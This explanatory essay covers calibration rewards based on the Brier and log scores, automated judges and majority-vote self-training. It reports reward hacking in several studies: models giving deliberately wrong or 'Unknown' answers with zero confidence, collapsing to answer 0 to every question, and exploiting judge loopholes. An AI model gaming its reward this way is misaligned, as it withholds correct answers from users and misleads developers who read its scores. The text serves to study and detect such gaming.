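A fixed penalty teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above one threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a number instead. The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and ends with a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

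c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score, used as a penalty. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B with a version of group relative policy optimisation, using 20,000 HotpotQA questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs for a third of the questions and both for another third, so the model often had to answer with too little information. They also trained a copy of the model by rewarding only correctness, and repeated the comparison with 15,000 maths problems.

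Calibration error here is the gap between the stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, averaged over ten bands of confidence. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Test questions | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
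| HotpotQA | with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Six other datasets | correctness | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Six other datasets | with Brier penalty | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Maths (trained on maths) | correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Maths (trained on maths) | with Brier penalty | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

The model trained for correctness alone gave a confidence of 90% or more for nearly every HotpotQA answer, so its confidence carried no information. Adding the Brier penalty largely fixed this with almost no loss of accuracy. But the improvement in calibration error overstates the gain, because a model that stated 62% for every HotpotQA answer would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of about 0.24, not much worse than the Brier-trained model's 0.21. The rise in AUC from 0.50 to 0.69 is better evidence that the model learned to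 give its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. With a different starting model, Qwen3-8B, AUC on HotpotQA rose only from 0.53 to 0.58, and the Brier score of 0.28 was worse than that of a constant confidence.

### A forecaster that can make its forecast come true

Proper scoring rules assume that forecasters can't affect the outcomes they predict, just as Finley couldn't stop a tornado. But a language model chooses the answer whose correctness it predicts, so it has some of the power over outcomes that Doolittle's djinn had. The model often can't find the right answer, but it can always give a deliberately wrong one and state a confidence of zero, which is then perfectly accurate. Training will reinforce this behaviour if it receives more reward than trying to answer correctly.

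If the reward is the Brier penalty alone, with no credit for right answers, a model can earn the maximum by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues used this reward to train a model they had already trained for correctness, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy fell to 0, while its calibration error and Brier score both reached 0, the best possible score.

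Credit for right answers prevents this only if it is large enough compared with the penalty. Let k be the weight on the Brier penalty. If the model has a chance p of being right and states p as its confidence, the penalty before weighting averages p(1 − p). Then

expected reward = p − k × p(1 − p) = p × [1 − k(1 − p)].

A wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. This is more than the expected reward for trying whenever the bracket is negative, which means

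p < 1 − 1/k.

At k = 1 the expected reward is p², so answering wrongly on purpose never increases it. At k = 2 answering wrongly on purpose does increase it whenever the chance of being right is below one half. With a chance of 0.3, for example, the expected reward is 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 for trying and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

For the log score, the average penalty at a confidence of p is

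H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

With a weight of 1, trying has an expected reward of p − H, where p is the chance of being right. This is negative when p is below about 0.65. Reducing the weight lowers this threshold but never removes it, because H shrinks more slowly than p as p approaches zero. At a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, giving up has the higher expected reward only when p is below about 0.013.

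Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, define the reward more generally, as f(c) for a right answer with confidence c and g(c) for a wrong one. If the reward is proper, and rises with confidence for right answers and falls with it for wrong ones, the model gains nothing from giving up as long as f is at least as large as g when c approaches zero. For the weighted Brier reward, f(c) is 1 − k(1 − c)² and g(c) is −kc². These approach 1 − k and 0, so the condition holds when k is at most 1. Tan and colleagues give limits of 1/2 for the Brier penalty with weight 2 and 0.64842 for the log score with weight 1, which match the derivation above.

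*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the safety of Damani and colleagues' reward to the Brier score being bounded, unlike the log score. Boundedness is only part of the explanation, because doubling the Brier score would keep it bounded but make the reward unsafe.

For a model that states its true chance of being right, a Brier weight of k makes giving up worthwhile below the same threshold as the earlier proposal would with a penalty of k − 1 for each wrong answer. Someone who wants answers only when they are more likely right than wrong could therefore choose k = 2, but a developer who raises k from 1 to 2 just to improve calibration would set the same threshold unintentionally.

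### The experiments of July 2026

Damani and colleagues had seen the log score fail only on an artificial task. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one, but the prompt also allowed it to answer −1 with a confidence of zero. When trained with the log score, the model gave that answer almost every time and got nothing right. With the Brier penalty at weight 1, it was right 34% of the time. On HotpotQA, where the prompt didn't offer the −1 answer, the model trained with the log score still got 59.5% right and showed no sign of gaming the score.

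Tan and colleagues found the behaviour on ordinary questions. They trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct, a model with about 3 billion parameters, on two sets of maths problems (BigMath and DeepMath-103K) and two versions of HotpotQA. In the modified version, they randomly removed two paragraphs from the text the model could use, which makes a question harder if either paragraph was relevant. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly after training.

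| Dataset and difficulty | Correctness only | Brier, weight 1 | Brier, weight 2 | Log, weight 1 | Log, weight 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, easy | 95.4 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 93.9 | 95.0 |
| BigMath, medium | 75.5 | 74.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 | 74.3 |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 27.5 | 31.4 |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1 | 51.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.3 |
| DeepMath, medium | 39.4 | 38.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.6 |
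| DeepMath, hard | 41.9 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.6 |
| HotpotQA modified, easy | 62.7 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 20.2 | 62.7 |
| HotpotQA modified, medium | 42.5 | 41.8 | 23.2 | 6.2 | 42.0 |
| HotpotQA modified, hard | 21.0 | 20.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 | 20.9 |
| HotpotQA | 65.7 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 64.7 | 65.4 |

On the modified HotpotQA, doubling the Brier penalty made the model lose 16% of its right answers to easy questions, 45% to medium ones and 54% to hard ones. With the log score at weight 1, it lost 68%, 85% and 90%. The losses rise with difficulty, as one would expect if the model gave up where its chances were worst. The log score should do more damage because giving up scores better across a wider range of chances. By the end of training, some responses consisted of "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The model showed no such gaming on any dataset with the Brier penalty at weight 1 or the log score at weight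 0.19. When Tan and colleagues gave no credit for right answers, accuracy was close to zero everywhere.

Tan and colleagues also trained Qwen 3 (4B) and Gemma 4 (E2B) on some of the data and report that the results largely agree with the theory.

The theory doesn't fully explain where the gaming occurred. With the doubled Brier penalty, giving up should score better than trying when the model has less than an even chance of being right. Yet the model kept trying hard BigMath problems, which it got right only a third of the time, and gave up on easy DeepMath problems, which it could have got right about half the time. The difference may depend on whether the model can distinguish questions it is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong. If it can't, the best policy is to try every question or none, depending on its average chance of success. That average is probably just below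 one half on DeepMath, where giving up on everything scores better. On the ordinary HotpotQA it is about 66%, well above the 50% threshold for the doubled Brier penalty and just above the threshold of about 65% for the log score. On the modified version, the model can often detect that the text lacks the answer, and it gave up selectively. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Tan and colleagues leave when gaming occurs to future work.

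The guarantee for a weight of 1 also assumes that the model states its true chance of being right, which an overconfident model does not. If its chance is p and it states q, its expected reward is p² − (q − p)². This is negative when q is more than twice p, so giving up would earn more reward than trying until the model learned to state a lower confidence. In the experiments, the Brier penalty with weight 1 evidently corrected the confidence before this incentive did much harm.

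Another reward that is safe in theory did worse. It gives c for a right answer with confidence c and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so the penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. On DeepMath, the model trained with it got 33% of easy questions right, 23% of medium ones and 29% of hard ones, compared with 53%, 39% and 42% for the model rewarded for correctness alone. Early overconfidence might be the reason, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the model gave up on questions or became worse at maths. On the other three datasets, this reward lowered accuracy by at most about 2.5 points.

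### Better confidence scores with fewer right answers

A model can improve its score on every common measure of confidence by giving up on hard questions. Suppose it has an 80% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, and states these chances accurately. The last column of the table shows its scores if it instead gives wrong answers to the harder half and states zero confidence in them.

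| | Tries every question | Gives up on the harder half |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 40% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.080 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Average reward, Brier weight 1 | 0.365 | 0.320 |
| Average reward, Brier weight 2 | 0.180 | 0.240 |

The Brier score more than halves and AUC rises sharply, because the model's stated confidence perfectly separates its deliberately wrong answers from its right ones. Only accuracy and the reward with weight 1 show that something has gone wrong. A developer who saw only the Brier score and AUC would think that the model had become much better at judging its own answers.

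Accuracy has to be reported with calibration and AUC, and neither of those two can replace the other. Damani and colleagues also took the model they had trained for correctness and used the probability it gave to the words of each answer as its confidence. On HotpotQA, this confidence had an AUC of 0.72, higher than the 0.69 of their own method, but a calibration error of 0.36. When they instead trained that model with the Brier penalty on only its analysis and stated confidence, the calibration error fell to 0.08 and accuracy stayed at 62%. AUC was only 0.53, so the stated confidence was about right on average but barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

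Tan and colleagues warn that overall accuracy may rise during training even as the model gives up on some questions, if it improves enough on the rest. Reporting accuracy by difficulty, along with the share of questions on which the model abstains, makes such selective gaming much easier to detect.

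## Agreement as the target: automated judges and majority-vote rewards

Rewards for calibrated confidence need questions with known answers. Essays, refusals and customer support usually have no answer key, so developers rely on agreement instead. They choose an automated judge, a language model that grades other models' outputs, because it agrees with human labels, or they train a model to agree with itself by treating its most common answer as correct. In both cases agreement is a proxy score, and the judge or model can raise it by giving the same answer every time.

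### A judge that accepts everything

Suppose people have labelled 1,000 outputs and found 50 unacceptable. One judge accepts every output. Another catches 40 of the 50 but also rejects 95 of the 950 acceptable ones. The unacceptable outputs are the positives, except in the last row of the table.

| | Accepts everything | Checks the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human labels | 95.0% | 89.5% |
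| TPR | 0 | 0.80 |
| FPR | 0 | 0.10 |
| Informedness | 0 | 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.39 |
| F1 | 0 | 0.43 |
| F1 with "acceptable" as the positive class | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Agreement is accuracy with the human labels taken as the truth. When humans reject few answers, a judge that accepts everything can therefore score higher than one that checks each answer, just as never forecasting a tornado would have been more accurate than Finley's forecasts. F1 gives the accept-everything judge a low score only if the developer has chosen the rare class, here the rejected answers, as the positive class.

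### What a judge does to a comparison

Developers mostly use judges to compare systems, for example to see whether a new version breaks a safety policy less often than the old one. Let x be the share of a system's outputs that are truly failures. The judge flags a share TPR of the failures and a share FPR of the rest, so the failure rate it reports is

TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x) = FPR + informedness × x.

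When two systems are compared, the FPR cancels:

reported difference = informedness × true difference.

For two systems with true failure rates of 10% and 5%, the second judge in the table reports 10% + 0.70 × 10% = 17% and 10% + 0.70 × 5% = 13.5%. The 5-point difference shrinks to 3.5 points, and a halving of the failure rate looks like a drop of about a fifth. The judge that accepts everything reports 0% for both systems.

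A developer who knows the judge's error rates can undo the distortion by subtracting the FPR and dividing by informedness, which recovers 10% and 5%. But the division enlarges the sampling error by a factor of 1/0.70, or about 1.4, so the systems are no easier to tell apart than before.

All this assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both systems. *Balanced Accuracy*, a position paper from Meta, warns that judges can favour outputs from their own model family, which breaks the assumption. If the judge's FPR were 0.10 on the first system and 0.15 on the second, it would report 17% and 18.3%, and the better system would look worse. A single informedness figure for both systems would hide this, so developers need to check the error rates for each system separately.

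### Which score finds the better judge

*Balanced Accuracy* concludes from the formula that developers should choose judges by balanced accuracy, which ranks them in the same order as informedness. It gives two examples from Meta's own evaluations, each with 1,000 labelled outputs. In the first, 8.3% of outputs were safety violations. The second tested for a required response format, and 20% of outputs were positive. The kappa and MCC values in the table were calculated from the reported counts.

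| | Safety, judge A | Safety, judge B | Format, judge A | Format, judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| FPR | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Agreement | 85% | 90% | 83% | 84% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| MCC | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

Judge B scores higher on raw agreement both times, and judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy. The paper treats A as the correct choice in both cases, but this doesn't account for noise. Developers grade a limited number of outputs, and a judge that raises many false alarms adds random variation to the rates it reports.

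Suppose that two systems have failure rates close to p, that the judge flags a share b of the outputs, and that the developer grades n outputs from each system. The reported difference then has a standard error of about √(2b(1 − b)/n). Dividing the reported difference by this, and using the earlier formulas for informedness and MCC, gives

true difference × MCC × √(n/(2p(1 − p))).

Only MCC depends on the judge. Informedness therefore measures how much of a true difference survives in the reported rates, while MCC, calculated at the failure rate of the systems being compared, measures how clearly that difference stands out from the noise. On the safety data the two judges are practically tied. On the format data, judge A would need about a third more outputs than judge B to detect a small difference equally well, although its balanced accuracy is higher. (With unlimited outputs the noise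 disappears, and any judge with positive informedness puts the systems in the right order.)

For broader evidence, the paper simulates 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges and five systems whose failure rates lie between 1% and 50%. The best judge is the one that orders the most pairs of systems correctly. The last column of the table shows the average share of pairs lost by using the chosen judge instead of the best one.

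| Judge chosen by | Found the best judge | Loss in correctly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

Accuracy's loss more than doubled when failures were very rare in the labelled examples. More labels helped up to about 1,000 or 2,000 and made little difference after that.

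The simulation probably exaggerates the gaps, because developers rarely have to choose among judges as bad as many of those it included. It drew each judge's TPR and FPR independently from anywhere between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were worse than guessing and would give a lower failure rate to the system that fails more. Choosing by accuracy can select one of these judges. At a failure rate of 10%, a judge with a TPR of 0.10 and an FPR of 0.20 is 73% accurate, while one with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.40 is 63% accurate. Choosing by balanced accuracy leads to this mistake only through sampling error.

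The simulation did not include kappa or MCC. Like Powers, the paper objects that kappa is meant for comparing raters. It also argues that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. But the correction is useful even then, because informedness scores guessing at zero and so gives no credit to a judge that accepts everything. Kappa's dependence on the base rate is a better reason to avoid it.

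Kappa is also a weak check when both raters are language models, because they may share the same mistakes. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used one language model to judge whether a model's reasoning supported its answer. They compared the judge's labels with those of two other models on a small sample and found kappas of 0.75 and 0.65. The evidence that the labels were right came from a separate small manual check, which found what they call fair alignment.

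### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Majority voting replaces the answer key with agreement during training. The model answers each question several times, the algorithm treats the most common answer as correct, and each response that matches it earns a reward of 1. This can work because the most common answer is often more likely to be right than a single answer. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time, the majority of 15 independent tries is right about 79% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 21% of the time, and the reward usually strengthens the wrong answer.

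In April 2026 Rahman and colleagues reported the results of continuing this training with Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 1,024 science questions. The model answered each question 16 times for the vote, and group relative policy optimisation updated it using eight of those responses. Its test results improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 the model answered 0 to every question and earned the full reward, because its answers all matched the majority vote.

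The researchers print two of the model's responses. In one, the model correctly works out that a solution needs 68.4 g of sucrose. In the other, it derives the right formula for the top speed of a wheel. Both give 0 as the final answer. Two responses are limited evidence, and only the researchers' description supports the claim that the model answered 0 to every question. If the two are typical, though, the model could still do the science and had just stopped reporting the result. That would resemble a badly placed threshold more than a worse ranking, but a developer who read only the final answers could not tell whether the model had lost the ability or stopped reporting its results.

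### Correcting the vote for chance

The reward includes agreement that would occur anyway. To correct for this, one can calculate kappa as before, but replace accuracy with the agreement among answers to the same question, and chance accuracy with the expected agreement. The expected agreement is the probability that an answer to one question matches the most common answer to another.

If a model always answers 0, its agreement and expected agreement are both 1, so kappa is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The convention used earlier for constant classifiers would set kappa to 0, while the uncorrected reward is at its maximum.

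Chance correction removes only the simplest form of the problem, however. Suppose that the questions have many different correct answers, and compare three ways of answering them:

| Behaviour | Agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out each question and gives its most common answer 60% of the time | 0.60 | about 0 | about 0.60 |
| Always answers 0 | 1 | 1 | undefined |
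| Answers 0 if the question has an even number of words and 1 if it has an odd number | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

The last rule has nothing to do with science and would almost never be right, yet its kappa is perfect if half the questions have an even number of words. Kappa can show that the answers depend on the questions, but not that they depend on them in the right way. Informedness could show this, but calculating it requires the correct answers, which majority voting was meant to make unnecessary.

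### What the 2025 studies found

Earlier work had given reason to expect the collapse of 2026. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) described how a model could exploit a majority vote, for example by answering 0 to every maths problem. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed and analysed a similar collapse in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of maths problems, with 32 responses to each problem, and tested it on competition problems it had not seen. At its peak, majority-vote training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy. On two of the sets, it matched training with the correct answers. On the third and hardest, DAPO, it reached about 75% of that performance, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then declined sharply. The reward jumped just as accuracy on the test problems fell. Instead of reasoning,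 the collapsed model wrote essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer each time.

Shafayat and colleagues explain that giving an identical response to every question is an optimal policy under this reward. Any model that always gives the same answer to the same question earns the maximum, including a model that is always right, so the outcome depends on which of these policies the model learns first. The researchers suspected that harder problems make the constant answer relatively easier to learn. When they trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, the model kept improving through three passes over the data. They could select these problems without knowing the answers, by choosing those on which the model's responses agreed most.

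The number of problems seems to matter as well. When the researchers trained on a test set of only 30 problems, the model came to answer nearly every problem consistently, but accuracy did not collapse. They suggest that the model's repeated answers to each of the 30 problems soon agreed, after which the reward gave it nothing more to learn. A large set keeps supplying new problems, and giving the same answer to all of them is a simpler way to earn the reward than settling on an answer to each.

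Rahman and colleagues' results also suggest that a model avoids the collapse when it is capable of solving the problems. Of the models they tested, only those specialised in maths improved with majority voting. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, did not, but another version of Llama3.2-3B did after they trained it on more maths text and 43,500 worked solutions with explicit reasoning. Training it on the same solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect.

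### Remedies for the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at about the same step on all their test sets, and that about 174 problems with known answers, 1% of the DAPO dataset, were enough to find that step. Training on majority votes therefore still required some known answers, though far fewer than ordinary training.

They also tried taking the majority answers once, from the original model, and keeping them fixed. Training was then stable and did about as well as with updated answers. Fixed answers remove the incentive to always give the same answer, because answering 0 earns a reward only where the original model's majority answer was 0. But the original model's mistakes stay in the answer key throughout training.

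Two other proposals, both from *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), make the collapse harder to reach but don't rule it out. One takes the majority answer from a rephrased version of the question, and the other takes it from a slowly updated copy of the model. A model that answers 0 to both versions of the question still agrees with itself, and a copy that follows the model will eventually answer 0 too. Training was nevertheless stable in the experiments. On a standard set of 500 maths problems, *Co-rewarding* raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base from 72.4% to about 81%, compared with 79.8% for ordinary majority voting and 82.6% for training with the correct answers.

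*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* proposes rewarding answers that the model's intermediate steps already favour over the other answers it gave. This would penalise a sudden switch from 68.4 g to 0 while some responses still had 68.4 g as their answer. But once the answer is 0 in every response, there is no other answer to compare 0 with. Zhang and colleagues add a bonus for unlikely steps, partly to keep the responses from becoming this uniform.

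### Using a judge's verdict as the reward

A separate judge avoids the circularity of a model voting on its own answers. But a judge that does well on a fixed set of outputs may do badly as a reward, because training changes the outputs.

Here the judge decides whether an answer is correct, so a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. Suppose a judge accepts 2% of ordinary wrong answers and 60% of one unusual kind, which makes up one wrong answer in a thousand. Its overall FPR is 2.1%, which looks excellent. If training then teaches the model to produce the unusual kind every time, the FPR rises to 60%, although the judge hasn't changed. The formula for comparing two systems then fails, as it does with a judge that favours its own family, because the error rates are no longer the same for both systems.

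Lyu, Zhao and Qin (*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, 2026) tested whether a developer could predict which weakness a model would exploit. They listed 14 known kinds of response that don't solve a problem but some judges accept. They measured how often each of seven judges accepted each kind, and how often the model produced it before reinforcement learning. Multiplying these two rates by the number of responses per step gives the expected number of undeserved rewards per step.

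With 256 responses per step, as in their experiments, a kind of response that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the model produces only 0.1% of the time would earn about 0.2 rewards per step. A kind that the judge accepts 30% of the time and the model produces 4% of the time would earn about 3. The second is the greater danger, even though the judge rejects it much more often.

The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, exploited a weakness in 12 of the 36 main training runs. The kind of response with the highest false positive rate (FPR) was exploited first in only 6 of these runs, and the kind the model produced most often was exploited first in 2. The kind with the highest product of FPR and frequency was exploited first in all 12. High overall accuracy did not prevent exploitation. Six of the judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.93 to 0.99 on the model's own answers. In a direct comparison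 of two judges on hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate one (0.979) in all three runs and the less accurate one (0.933) in one.

All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, where few other responses in a group earn a reward. A single undeserved reward on these problems moved the model about 2.6 times as strongly as one on easy problems.

Lyu and colleagues had to create the tendencies they studied. The untrained model produced the 14 kinds of response only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so they added examples, which made up about a quarter of its fine-tuning data. In three control runs without these examples, no exploitation occurred. The results therefore show how the judge's weaknesses and the model's tendencies combine, but not how often exploitation happens in ordinary training. They also come from one small model solving maths problems. In six further runs, the added examples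 made up only 3% to 3.8% of the data. The researchers set up these runs so that the product and one of its two factors gave different predictions, and the product's prediction was right every time.

It predicts only the first weakness that the model exploits. In several runs, another kind of response with a higher FPR took over later. In four runs, the researchers blocked one kind with a fixed rule, and each time the model either exploited a different kind or kept exploiting the one it had already found. They could see this because they also checked every evaluation with a separate rule-based program that had the correct answers and did not affect the reward.
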